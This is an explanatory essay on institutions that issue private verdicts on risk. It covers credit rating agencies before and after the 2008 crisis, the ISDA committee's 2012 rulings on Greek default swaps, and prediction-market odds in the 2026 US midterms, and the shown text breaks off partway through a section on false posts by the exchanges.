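Analysts study the borrower's accounts and the legal documents, run a model and propose a rating to a committee, which votes on it. *Unpublished Ratings*, in which the smaller agency KBRA defends its methods, presents the committee as a check on any one analyst's view. The committee may depart from the model, but for securities backed by pools of loans it must record why. Committees can also miss errors. Examiners at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) found that one agency had left a relevant method out of a rating for about five years, although several committees had reviewed the rating in that time.

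Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Since about 1970 the issuer, meaning the borrower or the bank that creates the security, has usually paid. The agencies' revenue from issuers approached $5 billion in 2006, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*. An issuer that dislikes one agency's likely grade can hire another, and this choice can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies estimate the losses on a security, and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. The lowest of the three estimates will average about 0.85 standard deviations below the truth. If the issuer hires only that agency, investors see a rating that is too generous.

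### From private opinion to public law

John Moody began grading railroad bonds in 1909. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy traces how regulators adopted such grades. In 1930 an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York devised a way to reduce a bank's bond portfolio to one number, a "desirability weighting" based on ratings. A year later the Comptroller of the Currency let national banks value bonds rated BBB or higher at what they had paid, but they had to write down part of the value of lower-rated bonds.

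The Comptroller went further in February 1936 and prohibited banks from buying speculative bonds. The ruling referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" to define the term and required at least two manuals in doubtful cases. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues did not meet the standard. Missouri's bankers protested that the agencies' record did not justify such power. In May the Comptroller told bankers in California that their directors were still responsible for investing prudently and that a rating did not relieve them of that duty. But a bank could hardly buy a bond that did not meet the standard, whatever its directors thought. The agencies had previously rated bonds only after their sale, but issuers now began to seek ratings beforehand.

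The 1936 ruling named no agencies. In 1975 the SEC created a category of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" for a rule on how much capital brokers had to hold. (Partnoy dates it to 1973, when the SEC proposed the rule.) A broker had to deduct a percentage from the market value of each bond it owned, and the deduction was smaller if recognised agencies had rated the bond highly. The SEC did not define the category, which made it hard for new agencies to enter. By the end of 2000 only Moody's, S&P and Fitch belonged to it, as the economist Lawrence White told the Senate in 2009.

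The SEC later used the category in its rules for money market funds, and other regulators adopted it for pensions and insurance. A 1984 law required a "mortgage related security" to have one of the top two grades from a recognised agency. Another SEC rule exempted the agencies from the liability that other experts, such as accountants, face for errors in a prospectus.

Bank capital rules gave credit ratings a direct financial value. Under a 2001 US rule, a bank that owned $100 million of ordinary home loans needed about $4 million of capital. If it owned AAA or AA mortgage securities instead, it needed $1.6 million, and if the rating fell to BB, it needed $16 million. A bank could therefore cut its capital requirement by more than half if it exchanged its home loans for top-rated securities made from similar loans.

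### Partnoy's "regulatory license"

In Partnoy's view, the agencies' ratings had become less informative. He argues that the agencies still prospered because they had started to sell what he calls a "regulatory license." He illustrates this with a company that grades meat. While customers are free to ignore the grades, the company has to be accurate to stay in business. Then the government allows people to buy only Grade A meat, and only a few approved companies may award the grade. Sellers now need the grade whether or not it is informative, so an approved company can pass meat full of fat and filler as long as it keeps the government's approval.

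The usual reply is that ratings do carry information. Partnoy himself cites a study of American bonds from 1900 to 1943, in which 10 percent of Moody's top-rated debt defaulted, against more than 40 percent of debt rated Ba, just below investment grade. Ratings changes also made the news, presumably because they contained information that not everyone already had. Partnoy answers that agencies often downgraded borrowers only after the bad news was public, so late downgrades could explain a high correlation between ratings and defaults. A downgrade can also raise a borrower's costs. After S&P and Moody's downgraded $1.1 billion of Chrysler's debt in 1991, the company's annual interest bill rose by $38 million.

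The 1900–1943 figures show that the agencies could rank bonds correctly by risk, but they are weaker evidence that the agencies judged the level of risk well, since one top-rated bond in ten defaulted over a period that included the Depression. Capital rules depend on that level because they attach a fixed amount of capital to each grade. Partnoy explains why issuers would keep paying for ratings that became worthless, but his argument does not require ratings to be worthless.

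The history is more open to dispute. Flandreau and Sławatyniec (2013), in *Understanding rating addiction*, show that US courts were using ratings as a standard of prudent investment well before the rules of the 1930s. This weakens the claim that regulators made the agencies important, but it leaves the mechanism largely intact, because a trustee who could cite a good rating in court already had a reason to want one, regardless of its accuracy.

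Partnoy proposed that regulators use credit spreads instead of ratings. A credit spread is the extra interest investors demand for holding a risky bond. Spreads change daily, and nobody has to pay an agency for them. But they would have been little help before the mortgage crisis. In 2006 investors demanded only slightly more interest on top-rated mortgage securities than on very safe debt, partly because they trusted the ratings.

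### How risky mortgages earned top ratings

To create a mortgage security, a bank buys thousands of home loans and sells investors claims on the monthly payments, called tranches. Losses fall first on the most junior tranche and reach the senior one only after wiping out everything below it. A rating agency uses a model to estimate how much loss the lower tranches must be able to absorb for a tranche to earn AAA. A bank could therefore obtain top ratings for most of a pool of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit histories.

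Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) uses an example with five loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default. The senior claim fails only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 0.05 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3.2 million. If the loans always default together, it is 1 in 20, the same as a single loan.

Real loans lie between the two. Suppose a housing slump has a one in ten chance, and each loan has a 41 percent chance of default in a slump and a 1 percent chance otherwise. Each loan's overall risk is still 5 percent (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01), and the correlation between any two defaults is about 0.3. The chance that all five default is then about 0.1 × 0.41⁵, or 1 in 863.

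| The claim fails if | Independent defaults | A slump one time in ten | Defaults always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one loan defaults | 22.6% | 13.7% | 5% |
| at least two default | 2.3% | 6.9% | 5% |
| at least three default | 0.12% | 3.3% | 5% |
| at least four default | 0.003% | 0.9% | 5% |
| all five default | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 863 | 1 in 20 |

Correlation makes the most junior claim safer and the senior claims much riskier. An analyst who checked every loan and correctly estimated each one's 5 percent default risk could still misjudge the senior claim's risk by a factor of several thousand.

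Few investors wanted the lower tranches of mortgage securities, so banks pooled these tranches and divided the pool into new ones. The result was a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and the agencies rated much of it AAA.

The table shows how the second round multiplies an error. In this example, a CDO holds one claim from each of five separate pools, and each claim fails if at least two loans in its pool default. If all defaults are independent, each claim has a 2.3 percent chance of failing, and all five fail about once in 170 million cases. If the model includes the slump, each claim has a 68 percent chance of failing when house prices fall everywhere, and all five fail about once in 69 cases. Lower tranches from Florida and California may look like separate risks, but they can fail together when house prices fall in both states.

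### Predicted and actual failures

S&P told investors that a AAA-rated CDO had a 0.12 percent chance of failing to pay within five years. Silver reports that about 28 percent of them defaulted, according to S&P's internal figures, which is more than 200 times the predicted rate. Bad luck does not plausibly explain a gap that large across so many securities.

Ordinary mortgage securities did better. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) tracked securities that banks had issued without a government guarantee. Those rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average by the end of 2013, and the AAA securities backed by subprime loans did particularly well. Yet the agencies had cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Many of the downgraded mortgage securities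 must therefore have repaid most of what they owed. A downgrade is a new forecast, so counting downgrades as defaults overstates the losses. The worst errors were in the CDOs, as one would expect from the calculation above.

The models relied heavily on data from years of rising house prices, when a borrower in trouble could sell the house or take out a new loan. Prices fell nationally by more than a quarter after 2006. But S&P acknowledged in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which it agreed to in a 2015 settlement, that statistical error was only part of the problem.

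In 2004 S&P was updating the model it used to rate CDOs. The head of the CDO group wanted the update to increase S&P's share of the market for some investment-grade deals and do little harm to its business in riskier ones. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought they would lose S&P business. A new version was due in July 2005, but S&P slowed its release after an investment bank that had seen it complained that S&P would lose its advantage in rating certain weaker pools. The model still looked like an impersonal procedure to outsiders, although customers had influenced when S&P changed it.

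S&P also delayed its downgrades. In November 2006 the head of the team that monitored mortgage securities sent colleagues a spreadsheet called "Subprime_Trouble." It showed that in more than half of that year's subprime deals, loans far behind on their payments equalled at least a quarter of the cushion protecting the lowest-rated tranche from losses. In February 2007 the team recommended a public warning on tranches from about 30 deals. A committee that included people who rated new securities approved warnings for only 11.

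The evidence of intent is mixed. After that meeting, the head of the team wrote that she was "fine with where we are," but several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives were blocking downgrades to protect the business. Between February and July, S&P kept rating CDOs full of subprime securities without adjusting its criteria to account for the downgrades its analysts expected.

### When a downgrade makes a debt less safe

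On 10 July 2007 S&P put 612 classes of subprime securities under review for downgrade, and two days later it announced large-scale cuts. Moody's also downgraded large numbers of securities that month. The Senate subcommittee concluded in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that these downgrades shocked the markets, forced sales of securities that had lost investment grade, and damaged financial firms around the world.

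Some funds could hold only investment-grade debt, so when securities lost that rating, these funds had to sell them at the same time. Banks that kept a downgraded security needed up to ten times as much capital, as in the $1.6 million example, and many had little to spare. Falling prices then reduced the value of similar securities held by firms that had sold nothing.

Private contracts added a third kind of pressure through rating triggers, clauses that require a company to post collateral or repay a debt at once if an agency downgrades it. The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on CDOs, and many of its contracts had rating triggers. All three large agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, and its trading partners demanded billions of dollars more in collateral. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. *Credit rating agencies and the subprime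 crisis* says the triggers helped to cripple AIG, but the company was already short of cash because of losses on mortgage securities.

This is a case of performativity, since judging a company to be weaker helped make it weaker. Home loans were less exposed to this effect, because a downgrade does not directly cause a family to miss a payment. But many subprime borrowers had counted on refinancing before their interest rates rose. Once investors stopped buying mortgage securities, lenders had little money for new subprime loans, and those borrowers could not refinance.

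If a rating agency expects trouble and downgrades promptly, it can cause sales that make matters worse, but if it delays, investors go on buying and prices eventually fall further. S&P's delay also protected its fees, so it is hard to defend as concern for the market.

### The inquiries and the 2015 settlement

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction." Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, notes that four of its members dissented from the majority's report. After its own two-year investigation of Moody's and S&P, the Senate subcommittee blamed competition for market share, poor models, and legal rules that made investors need high ratings. Partnoy had blamed those rules in 1999. Regulators had relied on the ratings too. SEC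 chair Mary Schapiro told the commission that many regulators, including her own agency, had wrongly assumed AAA securities would always be easy to sell.

When investors sued, the rating agencies argued that a rating is an opinion on a matter of public interest, so the US Constitution protects it as it protects a newspaper editorial. American courts had often accepted this argument for ratings that the agencies published to everyone. In 2009 a federal judge in New York, Shira Scheindlin, rejected it for ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors. Even a published opinion can be fraudulent if the speaker does not believe it, but an investor has to prove what the analysts believed.

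The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that S&P had lied when it promised that its ratings were objective and unaffected by its business relationships. S&P argued that such promises were too vague for anyone to rely on, even though its business depended on its credibility. The judge let the case proceed. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, without admitting that it broke the law. It also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of US debt.

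S&P was then the only rating agency the Justice Department had sued, although its rivals had given top ratings to similar securities, as the NZ Herald pointed out. Moody's settled comparable claims for nearly $864 million in January 2017. The settlements penalized the companies roughly a decade after they issued the ratings, too late to help investors decide what to buy.

### Removing ratings from federal rules

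The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators replaced their investment-grade test with a requirement that banks judge for themselves whether a borrower can repay. Banks may still consult ratings, and small banks with few analysts have good reason to do so.

The act also ended the agencies' exemption from liability for ratings in a prospectus. In response, the agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings there. SEC rules required issuers of many loan-backed securities to disclose the ratings, so new public sales of these securities nearly stopped. Within days the SEC told Ford's finance arm that it could leave the ratings out, and it later extended that permission indefinitely, so the agencies avoided the new liability. Partnoy (2017), in *What’s (Still)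 Wrong with Credit Ratings*, argues that regulators thwarted the reforms at every opportunity.

Congress left the payment system largely alone. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, but a 2006 law prohibits the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Its examiners can check whether an agency follows its own procedures but cannot judge the quality of those procedures. In 2013 they found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, according to Carrier Management (2013). In the 2024 examinations, they still found conflicts of interest. An analyst at one large agency had voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned, and a senior employee involved in sales at a small agency had pressed an analyst to change numerous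 ratings.

### Reliance on ratings in 2025 and 2026

Moody's, S&P and Fitch issued about 94 percent of the 2.1 million ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, down from almost 99 percent in 2007. The SEC still has a category of recognised agencies, and its examiners published their latest annual report on them in April 2026. Many investment funds and loan contracts still refer to ratings, a practice Dodd-Frank did not prohibit. When the Federal Reserve bought corporate bonds during the pandemic in 2020, it limited most purchases to companies that had an investment-grade rating just before it announced the programme.

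The largest remaining legal role for credit ratings is in insurance, which is regulated by the states and not covered by the federal requirement. Insurers commonly use ratings to calculate how much capital they need, much as banks did before the crisis. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which sets common standards for the states, accepted ratings from any agency registered with the SEC. In November 2024 it acknowledged that this could amount to "blind reliance," because the SEC does not judge whether ratings are reasonable.

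Many of these ratings are now private, meaning that contracts restrict who may see them. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) links their spread to private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds and other non-banks make directly to companies. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings on insurers' investments, and a study by the insurance commissioners' association found these ratings notably higher, on average, than the grades its own analysts gave. KBRA disputed the statistics and maintains that the same analysts and committees produce its published and unpublished ratings. Outsiders cannot see the private ratings, so they cannot settle the dispute by comparing them with later defaults, as they could with the AAA ratings of 2006.

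In August 2024 the association gave its own analysts a way to challenge a private or published rating. If they find that an agency's grade does not reasonably reflect the risk, they can replace it with their own assessment.

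## Greece in 2012: private verdicts on whether a state had defaulted

Within two weeks in early 2012, private bodies gave conflicting answers on whether Greece had defaulted on its debts. S&P announced a default on 27 February. On 1 March a committee of banks and investment firms found that no "credit event" had occurred, but on 9 March it found that one had. The committee worked under the rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset or event. No official process could settle the matter, because there is no bankruptcy court for states.

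### The exchange and its unwilling participants

Greece lost access to the bond markets in April 2010, six months after a new government revealed that the country had understated its debts for years. Other euro area governments and the International Monetary Fund lent it money, and in October 2011 euro area leaders called for private bondholders to share the cost. Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati (2013), in *The Greek Debt Restructuring*, describe the offer Greece made on 24 February 2012. For every €100 of old bonds, investors would get €15 in short-term notes from the euro area's rescue fund, €31.50 in new Greek bonds maturing between 2023 and 2042, and a security linked to economic growth, which turned out to be nearly worthless. The three economists estimate that bondholders lost between 59 and 65 percent of the value of their holdings.

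Each bondholder had a reason to refuse the new terms and hope that the others would accept, since a Greece with far less debt might repay the remaining bonds in full. A collective action clause prevents this by letting a large majority of holders accept new terms on behalf of everyone. Most Greek bonds had no such clause, but Greece had issued about 86 percent of the eligible debt under its own law, and on 23 February its parliament added one to those bonds retroactively. Holders of at least half of that debt had to vote, and holders of two thirds of the voting amount had to agree. All the Greek-law bonds counted as one pool, so an investor could not block the deal by buying a single small issue.

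According to the Greek Ministry of Finance (2012), holders of €152.0 billion of the €177.3 billion in Greek-law bonds accepted or consented to the exchange, and holders of €9.3 billion voted against it. Holders of about 91 percent of the debt therefore took part, and those in favour held 94 percent of that amount. Greece used the clauses to impose the exchange on the remaining holders of these bonds. Foreign-law bonds had separate rules, and investors holding €6.4 billion of debt, nearly all of it under foreign law, stayed out. Up to July 2013, Greece paid these investors in full as their bonds fell due.

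### Why officials wanted it to be voluntary

A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower suffers a credit event, as defined in the contract. Unlike with most insurance, the buyer need not own the debt.

Xafa (2013), in *Life After Debt*, recounts that euro area officials insisted on a voluntary deal to avoid a credit event. Many in the markets thought the officials feared a repeat of 2008, in which firms that had sold protection on Greece would go bankrupt. But if investors lost most of their money and their swaps paid nothing, others might decide that protection on government debt was useless and sell the bonds of other indebted southern European countries.

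Calling the debt cut "voluntary" was already questionable, because much of the debt belonged to banks and other institutions that their regulators and governments could pressure. Under the swap contracts, a debt cut was a credit event only if it bound all holders, so an investor who accepted a loss under pressure could have collected nothing on the swaps.

### From 27 February to 9 March

On 27 February, S&P downgraded Greece to "selective default," the grade it gives a borrower that defaults on some debts but keeps paying others. Greece had not missed a payment, but it had unilaterally changed the terms of its bonds, which S&P considered "a de facto restructuring and thus a default," according to CNNMoney's *S&P downgrades Greece* (2012). S&P said it would probably treat the default as cured once the bond exchange was complete.

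The European Central Bank (ECB) responded the next day by refusing Greek bonds as collateral for its ordinary loans to banks. The ECB's *Eligibility of Greek bonds used as collateral in Eurosystem monetary policy operations* (2012) cites Greece's rating as a reason, so a private grade had official consequences, as it had under American bank rules. Banks could still borrow from their national central banks through an emergency scheme.

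Nine days later the ECB accepted the bonds again, although S&P had not raised its rating. By then, euro area governments had activated a scheme to support the bonds' quality, backed by €35 billion of the rescue fund's own bonds. The ECB also suspended its minimum rating requirement for Greek debt until further notice, according to its *Eligibility of bonds issued or guaranteed by the Greek government* (2012).

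The ISDA committee considered two questions on 1 March. The first was whether private investors now ranked behind the ECB, Greece's largest bondholder, and other central banks. Just before the offer, Greece had swapped the central banks' bonds for a new series with the same payments but exempt from the exchange. Such a demotion of private investors, called subordination, could be a credit event. The second question was whether Greece had already reached an agreement with private bondholders that counted as a restructuring.

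The committee unanimously answered no to both questions, according to an ISDA notice (2012). It found that the central banks' swap did not meet the definition of subordination, and said it had received no evidence of an agreement of the required kind. It added that events were still unfolding and that market participants could submit new questions.

By 9 March Greece had the votes it needed and was using the clauses. The committee met again that day and unanimously found a credit event because the clauses had reduced the payments due to all holders of the affected bonds (ISDA, 2012). The same day, Fitch lowered Greece to "restricted default" once officials confirmed that the exchange would go ahead. It had explained nine months earlier how it would treat such an exchange (Mondo Visione, *Fitch Downgrades Greece To 'Restricted Default' From 'C'*, 2012). Moody's also called the exchange a default,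 Business Recorder reports, but left its rating unchanged because Greece already had the lowest grade.

S&P and the committee largely agreed on what Greece had done, but they asked different questions about it. S&P asked whether Greece had changed its promises without its creditors' consent, which it did on 23 February. The committee asked whether the change had reduced what every holder would receive, which happened only when Greece used the clauses. Neither answer was a general verdict on Greece's solvency.

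### How the committee decided

Before 2009 no central body decided whether a credit event had occurred. That became a problem as regulators pushed for swaps to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. If two pairs of traders reached different conclusions about the same event, a clearing house could owe money on one contract and collect nothing on the matching one. ISDA's standard contract therefore binds its users to the decisions of regional committees.

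ISDA's *Greek Sovereign CDS Credit Event Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2012) sets out the procedure used for Greece. The committee had fifteen voting members, and ISDA itself had no vote. Ten of the members were dealers, the banks that trade swaps with customers, and they qualified by trading volume. The other five were investment firms drawn at random from a pool of larger ones. Anyone with a swap could submit a question with public evidence, and the committee took it up if one member accepted it, or two if the question was anonymous.

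A finding needed 80 percent of the votes, or 12 out of 15. The ten dealers could not reach that number alone, and any four members could prevent a decision. If a vote fell short, the question went to three independent experts. Both Greek decisions were unanimous, so neither went to review. The committee published each decision along with every firm's vote.

The committee decided by a vote under a contract, not by an algorithm. The rule for counting the votes was mechanical, but each firm had to interpret the definitions and apply them to the evidence. The committee had firmer authority than an election decision desk because buyers and sellers had agreed in advance to accept its answer, though that authority covered only their swaps.

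### The auction and the payout

An auction then determined how much the sellers of protection owed. In such auctions, dealers submit prices at which they would buy or sell the borrower's bonds, along with requests to buy or sell them, and these are used to set a single price. Each seller of protection pays the bond's face value minus that price.

Greece had issued the new bonds on 12 March, a week before the auction. Too few of the old ones were left, so the committee decided to use the new bonds. The final price was 21.5 cents per euro of face value, in line with the market price of the cheapest new bond, so a buyer with €100 of protection received €78.50.

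That almost exactly covered an investor's loss from the exchange, but the match depended on the mix of notes and bonds in Greece's offer. The auction priced €100 of new bonds, while an investor had received only €31.50 of them for each €100 of old ones. The rescue fund's notes happened to make up the difference. The table compares the actual offer with a hypothetical one that has an equal face value of new bonds instead of the notes, assuming the same bond price and ignoring the growth-linked security.

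| Value per €100 of old bonds | Actual offer | Same offer without the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue-fund notes | €15.00 | €0 |
| New Greek bonds at 21.5 cents per euro | €6.77 | €10.00 |
| Payment from the swap | €78.50 | €78.50 |
| Total | €100.27 | €88.50 |

Zettelmeyer and his co-authors could not tell whether the result was accidental or intended, but thought Greece's offer might have been designed partly to make the swaps pay out properly. They also cited a proposal by Duffie and Thukral to value everything an investor receives in an exchange, instead of a single bond. ISDA's 2014 definitions adopted a version of that idea.

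Sellers of protection had a combined exposure of about $3.2 billion, net of each firm's own purchases. At the auction price they owed 78.5 percent of that, or about $2.5 billion. (Zettelmeyer and colleagues give the payout as €2.5 billion, but by their own figures the total amount insured was less than that.) The payout was small compared with the exchange of nearly €200 billion, and no chain of bankruptcies followed. Net protection had fallen from more than €7 billion at the end of 2009 as protection became more expensive.

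In hindsight the officials' fear looks exaggerated, particularly since the total exposure across the market was public. But that total did not show whether one firm owed most of the money, which had been the danger with AIG.

### Did members vote for their own positions?

The committee's members worked for firms that traded the swaps, so a finding could earn or cost their employers money. IFR's *ISDA proposes independent committee for CDS panels* (2025) reports that this conflict of interest has long made the committees controversial. ISDA defended the process in 2012 by saying that members only applied written definitions to public facts and had no power to decide what would be good policy. Votes were also recorded, so a firm could not support an absurd reading in secret.

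The defence is convincing for 9 March. The definition covered a cut in principal that bound all holders, and Greece had publicly imposed one. The different answer on 1 March also has an innocent explanation, since Greece had not yet used the clauses.

The subordination question left more room for judgment. Private investors were about to lose more than half of their money while central banks holding similar bonds would lose nothing, and a layman might well say the investors had been ranked below the central banks. The committee stated that the facts satisfied neither part of the definition but did not explain why. Outsiders could see how each firm had voted, but not its reasoning or which swaps it held.

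The fifteen firms' unanimous vote would have been weak evidence of impartiality if most of them had stood to gain from the same answer. This was possible because every swap has a buyer and a seller, so gains and losses cancel across the whole market but not necessarily among fifteen firms. Dealers also had a shared interest in keeping swaps credible, since customers would stop buying protection that never paid out. On 9 March that interest favoured what was clearly the right answer under the contract, but it may not always do so.

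Honest voting by the committee could not have fixed a flawed definition of a credit event. Months earlier, ISDA had said that the voluntary plan then under discussion did not appear likely to be a credit event. If Greece had completed its restructuring without using the collective action clauses, the committee could have applied the contract faithfully and still left investors who took large losses with worthless protection.

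### Taking the decision away from traders

GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes a reform requiring member firms to have written procedures for managing conflicts of interest and to choose voters who do not work in areas such as credit trading or lending. These voters, however, still work for firms with money at stake.

In late 2023 ISDA commissioned the law firm Linklaters to review the committees. Linklaters found the process effective overall but in need of some improvement. This finding offers little reassurance about conflicts of interest, because ISDA had asked the firm not to examine the substance of any past decision (Linklaters, 2024). ISDA also excluded the auctions from the review. A consultation later in 2024 found broad support for a separate governance body, fuller publication of decisions and up to three independent members (BCG Expand,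 *ISDA Publishes Results of DC Review Consultation*, 2024).

The committees had also shrunk. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' published record of a July 2025 vote on rule changes lists eleven firms, eight of them banks and three investment firms. The banks' share had risen from 67 to 73 percent, so they needed only one investment firm's vote to reach 80 percent.

A new governance committee began work that month. In October it voted to look for an outside administrator, on the premise that the process would change to "generally remove market participant decision making," according to its minutes (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2025). Thirteen of the sixteen firms listed as attending were banks or investment firms, so traders were voting to give up most of their own power. The committee also advanced a rule that would require the committees making the rulings to publish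 adequate reasons for every material decision, which they had not done for the subordination ruling.

In June 2026 ISDA and the governance committee chose S&P Global Market Intelligence as administrator. It will act as secretary, run the website and work on the planned move to a decision-making body without market participants, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA And The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee Select S&P Global* (2026). The administrator's parent company also owns the agency that declared Greece in default in 2012, three days before the determinations committee found that no credit event had occurred.

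## Prediction market prices in the 2026 US midterm elections

Members of the public can bet on elections on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets. By 2026 news organisations were also showing these markets' prices to people who had never placed a bet. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which decided every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, Democrats won control of both chambers. Kalshi's trading volume on elections passed $2.5 billion in that cycle, up from $1.3 billion in the 2024 cycle, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Volume overstates the money at risk because it counts a contract again each time someone resells it.

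### How trading sets a price

A Yes contract on a candidate pays $1 if the candidate wins, and a No contract pays $1 if the candidate loses, so a pair of them is always worth $1. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes how Polymarket issues these contracts. If one trader offers 70 cents for Yes and another offers 30 cents for No, the exchange combines their money into a dollar and gives each trader the contract they wanted.

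A trader who thinks the candidate has an 80 percent chance expects Yes to pay 80 cents on average, and so expects to make 10 cents by buying it for 70. A trader who puts the chance at 60 percent expects the same profit from No, which costs 30 cents and would pay 40 on average. Orders for Yes raise its price and orders for No lower it. If they balance at 70 cents, people read the price as a 70 percent chance. Fan and colleagues note that this reading assumes traders are indifferent to risk and lose nothing by waiting for their money.

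Most real traders are unwilling to stake everything on one contract. In 2006 the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz worked out the price if all traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard way to model such caution. A trader with wealth *w* who believes the chance is *p*, and who faces a price of π, wants to hold this many Yes contracts:

*x* = *w*(*p* − π) / [π(1 − π)]

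A negative number means buying No. Every Yes contract has a matching No, so the values of *x* must add up to zero across all traders. The term π(1 − π) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

π = (sum of *w* × *p*) / (sum of *w*)

The price is an average of traders' opinions, weighted by their money. If 99 people with $1,000 each put the chance at 60 percent, and one person with $100,000 puts it at 80 percent, the price is about 70 cents. This weighting makes the price more accurate if the richest trader made the money by predicting elections correctly, but less accurate if it came from somewhere else.

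### Fees, delay and thin trading

Fees make the price a less precise measure of traders' estimates. If each contract carries a fee of 1.5 cents, buying Yes at 70 cents makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 71.5 percent, and buying No at 30 cents only for someone who puts it below 68.5 percent. The price can stay at 70 cents while everyone's estimate changes within that range.

A delay in payout matters most when the outcome is nearly certain. If traders can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar that arrives in 60 days is worth about 99.3 cents today. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a price of 99 cents may reflect the wait more than doubt about the winner.

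Thin trading is a bigger problem because so many contracts attract little money. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, covers 7,466 markets on House and Senate races, 16 times as many as in 2024. The collective calculated that on 10 August, 87 percent of these markets held less than $10,000, and ten accounts had made 17 percent of all congressional trades on Polymarket by value. Its *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that the top 1 percent of accounts control 68 percent of midterm betting on Polymarket. One person can own several accounts, so the true concentration may be higher.

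Limits on the size of a bet do little about this. The terms of Kalshi's Senate contract, *SENATEPARTY*, let an individual hold a position of up to $3 million on one outcome, which is 300 times the amount in a market that holds $10,000.

### Can a bettor manipulate the odds?

Someone might accept a loss to raise a candidate's price, hoping to attract donors or discourage opponents. This works only if other traders are slow to bet against the inflated price. During the 2000 presidential campaign, the economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed large random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by a university. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels.

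In a less reassuring study, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) randomly disturbed prices in 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet mainly with play money, and could still see the effect 60 days later, although it had partly faded. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. The Texas Senate race, which drew nearly $100 million on Kalshi, had all three protections, while a House race with a few thousand dollars in it probably had none.

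Even when a bet looks suspicious, the trader's motive is hard to prove. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that one trader on the Intrade exchange lost nearly $4 million backing Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the 2012 campaign. The trader may have wanted Romney to look competitive, or may have expected him to win.

Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8 percent of the shares traded in Polymarket's contracts on wars and other conflicts as wash trades, which leave the traders' positions unchanged. Such trades can make a neglected market look busy, so high volume is weaker protection than it seems.

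### Market odds in the news

Starting in November 2025, the exchanges signed agreements to show live odds in other companies' coverage. Kalshi's partners include CNN and the business channel CNBC, while Polymarket's include Dow Jones, Yahoo Finance and the newsletter platform Substack. Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would show Polymarket odds in *The Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's*.

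*The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026), an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that news organisations and prediction markets have largely not disclosed who pays whom in their deals, or how much. It suggests that publishers may need the revenue, while the exchanges gain respectability as regulators decide whether to treat them as financial markets or as gambling. News organisations had made deals with sports betting companies before, but Nik Usher, a communication scholar, points out in the article that casinos never claimed to offer the kind of insight that an opinion poll does.

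A market price also looks very different from a poll result. Axios' *New Jersey governor's race* (2025) describes a hypothetical electorate of 100 people whose votes are already known, 51 for one candidate and 49 for the other. A poll would show a close race, while a market would give the leader a nearly 100 percent chance of winning. Both numbers would be right, but a viewer who mistakes the market price for a vote share will expect a landslide.

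Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested for this confusion in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In a survey experiment about a hypothetical Senate race, some people saw expected vote shares and others saw the chance of winning. Seeing the chance of winning made people more certain of the outcome and confused many of them. In a second experiment, a game in which voting cost money, people voted less often when the probabilities were lopsided.

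*Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026) reports that election officials had the same worry in 2026, fearing that long odds would keep people from voting and that large wagers would influence fundraising. The experiments only partly support the fear about turnout, because they tested statistical forecasts rather than market odds, and the cost of voting in a game is a poor substitute for that of actually going to the polls. Westwood and his co-authors also thought the effect would mainly hurt the candidate who is ahead, whose supporters feel safe staying at home. If so, lopsided odds would tend to help the underdog.

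### False posts by the exchanges

Kalshi and Polymarket also run popular accounts on X, where they post news alongside their odds. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* lists several false or unsupported posts:

- Polymarket attributed an invented quotation to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who publicly denied having said it.
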